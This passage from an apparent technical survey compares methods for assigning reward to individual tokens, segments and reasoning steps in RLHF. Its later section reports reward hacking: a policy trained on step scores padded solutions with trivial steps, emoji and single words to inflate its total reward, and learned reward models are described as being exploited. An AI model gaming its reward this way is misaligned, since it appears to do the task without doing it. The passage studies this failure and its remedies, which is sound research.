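On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, graded token rewards scored 5.04, and rounding the same discriminator's output to −1, 0 or +1 scored 4.89. PPO with a sequence-level reward scored 4.68 on the original preference data and 4.21 on the edited pairs. This drop contradicts Xu and colleagues, whose sequence-level training improved greatly with edited data. The two experiments used different datasets, base models and editors, and neither isolates the cause.

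In each experiment, models from one developer both made the corrections and judged the results, so the judgments could favour answers in the correcting model's style. *TLCR* also reports a human evaluation in which five annotators chose their favourite among four systems' answers to 100 prompts. Its answers received 45% of the votes, compared with 25% under an even split.

Using edit labels requires calling a strong model once per training pair and training a reward model or discriminator. The discriminator agreed with 81.4% of GPT-4's labels on test data, but this doesn't measure its agreement with people. An edit may also mark where the answer was easiest to repair rather than where it first went wrong. In translation, detectors that mark erroneous spans supply similar labels without rewriting the text.

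Positive and negative token rewards both matter. When *TLCR* removed the negative rewards, the policy increased its total reward by writing longer answers, and when it removed the positive rewards, the answers became shorter. In both cases, the policy moved far from the initial model.

### Dividing up a reward model's score

Redistribution methods take the score that a reward model gives to the whole answer and divide it among the tokens, which requires no editor.

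*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces attention-based credit (ABC), which divides the reward among tokens using the reward model's attention weights. Reward models are usually transformers, networks in which each position uses attention weights to combine information from other positions. The model computes its score at the last position, so the weights there indicate how much each token contributed. ABC takes these weights from the last layer, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescales them so that the weights $\alpha_t$ of the answer's tokens add up to 1. Each token then gets $\alpha_t R$, where $R$ is the score for the whole answer. The reward model computes the weights anyway, so the method adds almost no computation.

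Suppose the answer about the Earth's crust scores 0.4, and half of the attention falls on the mistaken word "iron". ABC then gives "iron" a reward of 0.20, the largest in the answer. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the answer's score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges this limitation but notes that an answer with both good and bad parts should score close to zero, which reduces the harm.

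*Prefix differences.* RED, the method of Li and colleagues described earlier, rewards each token by the change in score when it is added, so a token that lowers the score gets a negative reward. RED needs no retraining and only one pass through the reward model, because a transformer computes an internal state at every position and RED applies the scoring layer to each one. If the score is 0.5 after "Oxygen", rises to 0.9 after "silicon", stays there after "and", and falls to 0.4 after "iron", then "iron" gets a reward of −0.5.

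*Shapley values.* RED measures each token only against the text before it. *SCAR* uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It splits the answer into $N$ units, such as words or phrases, and averages the change in score from adding a unit over every order in which the units could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

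Here $P$ is the set of all units, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for the answer when blank spaces replace every unit outside $S$. The score of an empty answer is set to zero.

If the units "Oxygen, silicon" and "and iron" score 0.9 and −0.3 alone and 0.4 together, the first unit adds 0.9 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, an average of 0.8. The second unit adds −0.3 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, an average of −0.4. *SCAR* assigns each unit's average as a reward at the unit's last token.

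| Part | Edit label | ABC | RED | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, | 0 | +0.08 | +0.5 | 0 |
| silicon | 0 | +0.08 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| and | 0 | +0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| iron | −1 | +0.20 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Total | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The edit label penalizes the mistake but doesn't credit the two correct elements, because the editor didn't change them. The redistribution methods must distribute the whole 0.4, so they also credit what the answer got right. ABC gives "iron" a reward, while the other three give it a penalty.

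Computing exact Shapley values requires the reward model to score every subset of an answer's units, and an answer with 20 units has more than a million subsets. *SCAR* reduces the number of units by grouping tokens into phrases with a grammatical parser, or into sentences when answers are long. It also uses an approximation called the Owen value, which treats distant groups of units as single blocks, so that the number of subsets to score for $N$ units grows with $N^2$ instead of $2^N$.

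### What redistribution achieved

The first tests of ABC, in 2024, compared it with ordinary PPO and with a method that split the score evenly across the tokens. On a task of writing positive film reviews, ABC needed fewer than half as many steps to reach PPO's best reward. In dialogue, ABC averaged 6.55, the even split 6.44 and PPO 5.78. The even split used no information about which tokens deserved the score, yet it achieved most of the gain over PPO. When the reviews had to be 140 to 160 tokens long, PPO runs often collapsed, while every method that spread the score remained stable. This is consistent with how PPO discounts distant rewards.

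Li and colleagues then found a case in which ABC, the attention-based method, did worse than PPO. When they trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions, the average reward rose from −1.85 to 3.48 with RED, 1.46 with PPO and only −0.43 with ABC. In comparisons with the starting model, GPT-4 preferred RED's answers 59.5% of the time and PPO's answers 33.5% of the time. RED's advantage depended on the task and the model. In summarization with the same base model, RED's reward was 0.222 and PPO's was 0.218.

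In 2025, *SCAR* reported higher test rewards than PPO: 9.27 against 6.86 for film reviews, 4.35 against 1.60 for summaries, and 7.31 against 6.93 for following instructions. Training maximises the reward model's score, so a higher score may partly reflect exploitation of the reward model's errors. When other language models judged the outputs, they preferred *SCAR*'s summaries to PPO's 61.2% of the time and its answers to instructions 56.3% of the time. Scoring every token separately took so much computation that it gave less reward per hour of computing than ABC, while scoring phrases gave more. This comparison used one run per method.

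ABC and *SCAR* both come with proofs that dividing the reward among tokens does not change the best policy. That conclusion is correct because every finished answer keeps its total reward, but neither method is pure potential-based shaping. Both divide the score after the policy has finished, so the reward for a token such as "Oxygen" depends on how the sentence ends. The proof for ABC assumes that the text so far determines the ending, which is true only if the policy always picks its most probable token.

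Dividing the total reward by attention can make PPO undervalue a word choice. For example, if ending with "aluminium" raises the total from 0.4 to 1.0 and the last word gets half the attention either way, that word's reward rises from 0.2 to 0.5. This is a gain of 0.3, although the choice added 0.6 to the total. The other 0.3 goes to the earlier words, whose rewards PPO leaves out when it updates the last one. RED avoids this problem because its reward for a token depends only on the text up to that token.

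### Weighting tokens by the direction of the update

These methods were designed mainly for PPO, while much of the work in 2026 adjusts how GRPO spreads its single advantage across tokens. The most recent example, *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu et al., October 2026), introduces DATC, which multiplies an answer's advantage $A$ by a different weight for each token.

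The weights come from the reward model's gradient, which estimates how the score would respond to a small change at each token. The size of the gradient shows only that a token matters. At each position, training raises or lowers the probability of the token that the policy wrote, and the probabilities of the alternatives move the other way. Hu and colleagues ask whether this particular change would raise the reward. They compare their approach to work in physics, which counts only the part of a force along the direction of movement.

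The calculation uses logits, the numbers that the policy converts into probabilities. Suppose the policy gives "iron" a probability of 0.6 and "aluminium" 0.4, and writes "iron".

1. Making "iron" more likely means raising its logit and lowering the other. This direction, $k_t$, is 1 minus the probability for the token written and minus the probability for every other token, so here it is (0.4, −0.4).
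2. One backward pass through the frozen reward model gives an estimated score for every possible token in that position. Say "aluminium" would score 1 point more. The effect on the reward of raising each logit, $g_t$, is then (−0.24, 0.24), if the spread of rewards in the group is 1.
3. The credit $d_t$ is the inner product of the two, $0.4 \times (-0.24) + (-0.4) \times 0.24$, or about −0.19. It is negative, so making "iron" more likely should lower the reward.

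If the advantage is negative, GRPO makes "iron" less likely, and $A d_t$ is positive because this should help. DATC gives more weight to tokens with a higher $A d_t$:

$$\tilde{A}_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{\exp(A d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(A d_j/\tau)}$$

The weights average 1, so the answer's mean advantage doesn't change. The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are, and a very high temperature gives ordinary GRPO. The formula exactly solves a trade-off between the predicted gain in reward and a penalty for unequal weights. In the main experiments, the temperature was raised for each answer until every adjustable weight was between 0.25 and 4.

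Suppose the four parts of the answer have credits of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −1, and $\tau$ is 1. An original advantage of −1 becomes −0.49, −0.49, −0.81 and −2.20 for the four parts, so "iron" gets most of the penalty. An original advantage of +1 becomes 1.41, 1.41, 0.86 and 0.32. Training then encourages "iron" the least, but still encourages it, because the weights can't be negative. DATC therefore has a milder form of ABC's problem with signs.

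Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 prompts. For each model, they used two starting points, the base model after light fine-tuning and the developer's instruction-tuned version. The table shows win rates in percent on AlpacaEval and the harder Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference system.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
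|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

DATC outperforms the other methods in every comparison, but its lead on the instruction-tuned Qwen model is smaller than the variation between its own runs. It increased computing time by 5.7% to 9.1%. It also requires access to the reward model's gradients, and the policy and reward model must share a vocabulary. Hu and colleagues leave tasks with specialized reward models, such as mathematical reasoning and code generation, to future work.

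In a further run on the Qwen base model, shuffling the weights among the tokens of each answer cut the AlpacaEval win rate to 32.6%, below GRPO's 37.4%, so uneven weights don't help unless they are on the right tokens. In a second run, keeping the sizes of $g_t$ and $k_t$ but ignoring the angle between them cut the win rate to 1.5%, lower than before reinforcement learning. P2T, another 2026 method, uses reward-model gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a token but ignores the direction of the update. It reached 36.4%, about the same as GRPO.

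RED did badly in the same comparison, at 13.2%. Li and colleagues had already found smaller gains for RED without PPO's value model, and GRPO also lacks a value model, so this result is weak evidence about how RED performs in the setting it was designed for. But it is a reason for GRPO users not to adopt RED unchanged.

### Do these rewards explain quality?

A common objection is that these methods describe the reward model rather than what made the answer good. Attention may describe even the reward model wrongly. *SCAR* points out that attention was not designed to divide credit and that the last layer's attention misses the processing in earlier layers. In its film review example, ABC gave much of the reward to the final full stop, while Shapley values gave the most to the word "moving". Li and colleagues also blame attention for ABC's poor result on question answering.

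Gradients predict the effect of a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word, but replacing "iron" with "aluminium" is a large change. RED and *SCAR* measure real changes in the score, but on unfinished or partly blank text, which may be very different from the reward model's training data. Even a method that explained the score perfectly would reproduce its mistakes. For example, if a reward model overrates confident wording, an accurate method will assign credit to confident words.

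Redistributing the reward model's score across tokens leaves the total unchanged, so it doesn't change the training goal. If the reward model scores confident answers too highly, a policy trained on a single score also learns from that error. Arguably, the token rewards only have to speed up learning, but they could also speed up the exploitation of a flawed reward model. The first experiments with ABC showed no sign of this, but did not study it in depth.

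Li and colleagues add that the division of credit needn't be accurate. They added random noise to RED's token rewards, as large as the rewards' normal variation within an answer, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still beat PPO with a single score per answer. But this test is easier than the real problem, because random errors average out over many answers, while a reward model that consistently overrates certain words repeats the same error.

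For DATC, Hu and colleagues compared the predicted gains with the effect of a real training step and found a rank correlation of 0.62 across 100 batches. But both quantities came from the same reward model's gradients, so the check can't show that the credit matches quality. The researchers also had seven people vote for the best of four answers to each of 120 prompts. DATC won 78 prompts, GRPO 20, P2T 18 and RED 4. This is better evidence that the training worked, because it doesn't depend on the reward model. But people judged whole answers, so the votes don't show that the weights fell on the words readers cared about. The objection therefore applies more strongly to using token rewards as explanations than to training with them.

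### Rewards implicit in a preference-trained model

A policy trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) provides token rewards without a separate method for dividing the score, because its score for an answer is already a sum over tokens. The derivation starts from the usual goal of maximising the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. The policy that does this best is

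$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term cancels. DPO can therefore put the log ratio in place of the reward and adjust the policy until the formula fits people's recorded choices. The result, $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$, is both a policy and a reward model. Its log ratio for a whole answer splits into one term per token:

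$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Zhong and colleagues reach the same terms by treating each token as a separate decision. For the best policy, each term equals the token's advantage, which is how much better the token was than expected. Rearranging Yang and colleagues' formula for the token reward gives the same result. If DPO found the best policy exactly, PPO could take the advantages from DPO's log ratios without waiting for a value model to learn them.

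Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and preference training cuts the probability of "iron" from 0.5 to 0.2. The reward for "iron" is then $0.1 \times \log 0.4$, or about −0.09. If the probability of "Oxygen" rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its reward is only about 0.005. RED gave "Oxygen" a large reward in the earlier example because the score rose when the word appeared. The log ratio gives it almost no reward because the reference model would nearly always have written it too.

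Zhong and colleagues call their method reinforced token optimization, or RTO. They first train a model with DPO and then run PPO with the reward

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and add an ordinary reward model's score, times $\beta_3$, at the last token. The second term is the usual drift penalty. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ and no final score, the reference model would cancel out and the policy would simply learn to copy the DPO model. The final score also keeps answers from becoming extremely long or short.

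In the 2024 experiments with Llama-3-8B, RTO had a length-corrected win rate of 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.5% for PPO and 17.4% for DPO alone. On Arena-Hard, the style-corrected rates were 20.3%, 16.2% and 13.2%, respectively. SimPO, a preference method that needs no reinforcement learning, came close to RTO on AlpacaEval 2 (25.5%) but not on Arena-Hard (14.5%). RTO matched PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, while PPO levelled off early.

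RTO differs from PPO in both where the reward comes from and which tokens receive it. To separate these two differences, Zhong and colleagues ran versions that kept RTO's total reward but moved it to the end of each sentence or of the whole answer. In another version, they subtracted the summed DPO rewards at the last token, so that the total equaled the reward model's score and the log ratios served only as reward shaping.

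| Total reward | Where it falls | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (PPO) | End of answer | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | End of answer | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO | End of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO | Every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Reward model, with log ratios as shaping | Every token | 27.5 | 19.2 |

Spreading RTO's reward across every token, instead of giving it at the end of the answer, added 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on Arena-Hard. The shaped version did about as well as RTO, so nearly all of the benefit came from the reward's placement and very little from the DPO model's addition to the total reward. A better reward model does not explain the result either, since RTO's had 1 billion parameters and PPO's had 8 billion.

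RTO requires more setup than RED, because developers must train a DPO model and run it alongside the policy. Zhong and colleagues estimate that smaller reward and value models offset this. They tested RTO on chat and summarization. They also list two methods from 2025 that extended implicit rewards. One of these, *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* by Cui and colleagues, applied the idea to reasoning.

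## Rewarding sentences, segments and reasoning steps

Zhong and colleagues got better results from rewarding every token than from rewarding the end of each sentence, but their versions differed only in where they placed the same token scores. A reward model can instead learn to score larger units directly, so that it doesn't have to score fragments of words. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares four units of reward: the whole answer, the sentence, the token, and a segment of a few words.

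### Cutting text by entropy

To find the segments, Yin and colleagues used the policy's starting model, before any reinforcement learning. At each position they computed the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} \pi_{\text{start}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \log \pi_{\text{start}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Entropy is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. A token starts a new segment if its entropy $H_i$ is above a threshold, which was 1.75 in the main experiments. With natural logarithms, five equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.61 and six have 1.79, so a new segment starts roughly where the model has six or more plausible options. After "Sierra", the word "Nevada" is almost certain, so the two stay in the same segment. This method assumes that a model can usually predict the rest of a phrase once it has begun, but not which phrase will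 come next.

The reward model gives each segment a score $r_k$, but nobody labels the segments. It learns from ordinary comparisons of whole answers, with the average segment score in place of the single score in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{k=1}^{N_w} r_k^{w} - \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{k=1}^{N_l} r_k^{l}\right)\right]$$

Here $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the numbers of segments in the preferred and rejected answers. Yin and colleagues chose the average after reading examples from their data, in which the preferred answers had more phrases that addressed the question. They note that other datasets may need a different rule.

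PPO adds the segment rewards up instead of averaging them, so the zero point matters, as it did for Xu and colleagues' token scores. Developers usually set it with the mean and standard deviation of whole-answer scores. Those numbers don't suit segments, whose typical score also changes over the course of an answer. Yin and colleagues therefore fitted two curves to the reward model's scores on existing answers, using each segment's relative position $p = k/N$:

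$$\text{mean}(p) = a \log p + b, \qquad \text{std}(p) = c \log p + d$$

They subtracted the mean for that position from each score and divided by the standard deviation. A segment with an average score for its position then earns about zero, which should remove most of the gain from adding average segments. Finally, they divided each segment's reward evenly among its tokens, so each token in a four-token segment with a reward of 0.6 gets 0.15.

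### How the four units compared

The main comparison used Phi3-mini Instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each unit and then ran PPO. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates include a correction for length.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Average AlpacaEval answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89 | 25.1 | 1,473 |
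| Whole answer | 27.05 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | 2,626 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 1,940 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 2,257 |

Rewarding segments gave the highest scores on both benchmarks, but scores for the other units didn't consistently rise or fall with unit size. Token rewards scored about the same as whole-answer rewards on AlpacaEval, where sampling error is about 1.5 points, and four points lower on Arena-Hard. Many of the "sentences" were only clauses, because the program split text at commas, colons and semicolons as well as full stops. Rewarding these units produced the longest answers.

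Token rewards did beat whole-answer rewards on two other starting models. With Phi3.1-mini, AlpacaEval results were 19.39% for whole-answer rewards, 22.48% for token rewards and 26.19% for segment rewards. Arena-Hard results, in the same order, were 19.5%, 23.2% and 28.5%. With Llama-3-8B, they were 21.20%, 23.84% and 25.11% on AlpacaEval, and 18.7%, 26.0% and 30.4% on Arena-Hard. These two models had only learned to imitate example answers, while Phi3-mini Instruct had already been through preference training. That may explain why token rewards helped Phi3-mini Instruct less, but three models are too few to tell.

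In one variant of the Phi3-mini experiments, Yin and colleagues kept the segment-level reward model but gave its average score once, at the end of the answer. This variant scored 27.15% on AlpacaEval and 30.9% on Arena-Hard, about the same as with an ordinary reward model. The segment-level model was therefore no better at scoring whole answers, and its advantage came from rewarding individual segments.

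That advantage depended heavily on the normalization. The AlpacaEval result fell to 19.64% without normalization and to 17.34% with one mean and standard deviation for all segments, both well below the 27.05% for a single score per answer. Results also depended on how the reward was spread within a segment. Putting it all on one token gave the best Arena-Hard result of any version, 39.1%, but with longer answers and only 25.98% on AlpacaEval. Giving every token the full segment reward made answers shorter and cut the Arena-Hard result to 23.0%.

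Performance was less sensitive to the threshold. Values from 1.75 to 2.25, which gave average segments of 10 to 22 tokens, all worked much better than 1.5, which produced shorter segments. The experiment therefore supports using roughly phrase-length segments for chat, provided that developers also scale the rewards correctly. Yin and colleagues used only PPO and didn't test mathematics or code.

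### Reward models that know only finished answers

An ordinary reward model performed badly when Yin and colleagues used it to score segments instead of training a new one. After reinforcement learning, the policy scored 14.39% on AlpacaEval and 11.1% on Arena-Hard, both lower than before. Its average answer shrank to 691 characters, which suggests that unfinished text mostly received negative rewards, so the policy learned to stop early.

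Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, found the same problem with whole sentences. They defined a sentence's reward as how much it changed the score of the text so far, as RED does for tokens and as Wu and colleagues had done to detect toxic sentences. When an ordinary reward model supplied the scores, the trained policy lost 76.5% of comparisons to one trained with their own sentence-level model. This was hardly better than the model they started from, which lost 79.1% of comparisons to the same policy.

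Their training algorithm had no value model and no discounting. The baseline argument implies that taking differences shouldn't change the average update in that setting, so the damage probably came from noise in the scores of unfinished answers. PPO's value model can learn to cancel such errors.

To learn from comparisons, a sentence-level model must combine its sentence rewards into a score for the whole answer. If every sentence has the same weight, the changes add up to a constant times the final rating, and the model is an ordinary reward model again. Qiu and colleagues instead used learned weights that depend on the text so far and on the complete answer. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on the changes of +0.2, +0.5 and −0.2 in the boiling-egg example, the answer would score 0.30, and the cooking times would account for nearly all of it.

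On RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers, the sentence model beat a whole-answer model by 2.7% on average and by more than 4% on reasoning. All the models were trained on the same data. The gains in reinforcement learning are less certain. The policy trained on sentence rewards won 58.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the policy trained on whole-answer scores, but only 51.4% after correction for answer length. It won 53.4% of comparisons with the token-level policy before the correction and 62.8% after.

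### What counts as a step, and who labels it

In a mathematical solution, the natural unit to score is a reasoning step. A step can be right or wrong, whereas a sentence of advice is usually just more or less useful. A process reward model scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it, while an outcome reward model scores only complete solutions.

Rewarding steps requires deciding where each one ends. Most developers cut at line breaks, and some train the policy to put each step on its own line. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the field has no principled way to tell where one thought ends, and that a badly placed cut can lead the model to penalize a valid partial step. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe alternatives, including methods that merge neighbouring steps and one that places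 cuts according to the model's confidence, much as Yin and colleagues did with entropy.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. They released the labels as PRM800K, a public dataset with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get the most from each label, they mainly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, since the model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the people, labelling solutions at random needed 2.6 times as much data as selecting them this way.

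The cheaper method is to sample continuations. A program cuts a solution off after some step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many attempts reach the right answer. In an example from *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), three of five continuations succeed, so the step gets 0.6. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.22. Math-Shepherd, an early method that *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) describes, uses the share of successful continuations as the step's reward. Checking every step this way takes a lot of computation, and Liu and colleagues mention a method, OmegaPRM, that finds the first error by binary search. For a solution with 32 steps, this takes tests at about five cut-off points instead of 32.

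*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) stresses that people judge whether a step is correct, whereas continuations estimate how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point. A correct first step on a very hard problem might score 0.02. The false first step "3 × 12 = 38" would score 0.2 if the model noticed and corrected the error one time in five.

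Some developers label a step correct if any of eight continuations succeeds. The false step would then be labeled correct with a probability of $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. These labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. Human labels avoid this dependence but are expensive. Liu and colleagues list methods that combine both kinds of label, for example by training a model with one output for correctness and another for the chance of success.

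### Adding, multiplying or taking the minimum

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, but most uses need a single score for the whole solution. Suppose three solutions have the following step scores, each intended as the probability that the step is correct.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| One mistake | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
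| One mistake, plus ten trivial steps | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, then 0.95 ten times | 11.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The sum ranks the padded, mistaken solution far above the sound one. Bonuses for correct steps have the same problem. Padding doesn't change the minimum, and it slightly lowers the product. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. When they used it to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, 78.2% of the chosen solutions had the right answer, compared with 77.6% for the minimum.

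Reinforcement learning algorithms, however, maximize a sum of rewards over time. A developer who uses each step's score as its reward is therefore adding the scores, perhaps unintentionally. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so no step could earn a positive reward.

A reasoning step can easily be correct without being useful, as the labels used by Lightman and colleagues show. In the first phase of their data collection, people chose among alternative next steps, and the solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made hardly any progress. The scoring rule that worked best counted neutral steps as correct. That does little harm when the scores are used to choose between finished solutions, but in training it would reward a policy for writing neutral steps.

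### Selection in 2023

Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model only to select solutions, and deliberately left reinforcement learning to later work. A version of GPT-4 with fixed weights wrote many solutions to each problem, the reward model picked one, and a program checked that solution's final answer.

On 234 questions from recent school examinations and competitions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the process model's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model's and 61.3% for picking the most common answer. The outcome model had been trained on a different and larger set of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found the two methods about equal on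 primary-school problems, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of step labels. The next section covers theorems comparing the two kinds of supervision.

A reward model that is good at selecting solutions from a set of samples may still work poorly in training. In selection, the scores don't affect the model that writes the solutions, so a flaw in the reward model matters only if one of the samples triggers it. Training makes high-scoring text more probable, so after thousands of updates the policy may write mostly text that the reward model overrates.

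### Needless steps and emoji

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect of training a policy on step scores. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a verifier's reward for the right final answer and a process reward model's score added at every step. The process reward model's training labels came from eight continuations per step.

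The policy learned to write more and more short steps. One published solution begins with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and ends with steps that consist of an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing". The reward model gave the last steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but these positive scores still added to the total reward, which reached 146.42. A right answer was worth 5, so six trivial steps with scores of 0.95 added more reward than solving the problem.

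Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, which they call Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and removes anything above zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Here $s_k$ is the process reward model's score for step $k$. With a threshold of 0.8, a trivial step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and a nonsensical one that scores 0.12 gets −0.68. Padding a solution with trivial steps therefore no longer raises the total reward. There is still an incentive to write fewer steps, because no step can add reward and any step that scores below the threshold reduces it.

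The second remedy, Delta, replaces each score with its difference from the next one. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards for the four steps are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. Starting from any of the first three steps, the rewards add up to that step's score, however many steps follow. A step is therefore credited with its own score and the verifier's reward, but not with the scores of later steps.

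Delta is not potential-based shaping, although both use differences between scores. Shaping rewards a step for raising the score above its previous level. Delta subtracts the later score from the earlier one, so a step's reward depends on text that the policy hasn't written yet. The total reward no longer encourages padding, but the updates still favour steps that the reward model scores highly.

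The table shows the accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems when the policy always picks its most probable token.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 |
| Verifier only | 30.58 |
| Verifier and outcome reward model | 30.57 |
| Verifier and raw step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16 |
| Verifier and normalized step scores, after two passes | 29.66 |
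| Verifier and normalized step scores, after five passes | 12.36 |
| Verifier and step scores with Clip | 30.30 |
| Verifier and step scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Verifier and step scores with both | 31.44 |

The outcome reward model added no benefit, presumably because the verifier already gave the same information more accurately. Normalizing the step scores only delayed the collapse. Gao and colleagues also found that, even with a fixed penalty per step, repetitive solutions could still get a higher total reward than correct ones.

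With both remedies, adding process rewards raised accuracy by 0.86 points over the verifier alone, or about 43 more of the benchmark's 5,000 problems solved. Gao and colleagues found similar small gains in nearly all their comparisons on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The evidence that step scores can do harm is much stronger than the evidence that they help, since careless use lowered accuracy by about 19 points and careful use raised it by about one.

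### DeepSeek's three reasons

A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained without process rewards. The report gives three reasons for dropping them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the process.

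DeepSeek used rule-based checks of the final answer and its format instead. With these rewards alone, a first version of the model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students. This result was a major reason verifiers became the normal source of reward for reasoning, since it showed that a policy could learn long and careful solutions without feedback on its steps.

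The DeepSeek-R1 report is weaker evidence against process rewards than people often think. *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, for example, says that R1's success demonstrates that process reward models are easier to hack than outcome reward models. But DeepSeek excluded learned outcome models too, so the report compares learned judges with fixed rules, and it gives no figures for a run with process rewards. DeepSeek also acknowledges that process reward models are good at reranking solutions and guiding a search, and says that its failed attempts don't show that the approach can't work.

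### Rewarding progress

Several groups have since tried to keep the detailed feedback while avoiding DeepSeek's objections. The most direct change is to reward progress instead of correctness, so that each step's reward is how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. A correct but trivial step leaves that chance unchanged and earns nothing. Kang and colleagues reward turns of a conversation on the same principle.

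Liu and colleagues credit Setlur and colleagues with using this kind of difference as the label for a process reward model. If the model predicts the current policy's chance of success, the difference is just the advantage, which PPO already estimates, so a better estimate can reduce noise but not change the direction in which the policy is trained. Setlur and colleagues measured progress with a separate policy, whose continuations can show that a step is useful even when the current policy can't yet build on it.

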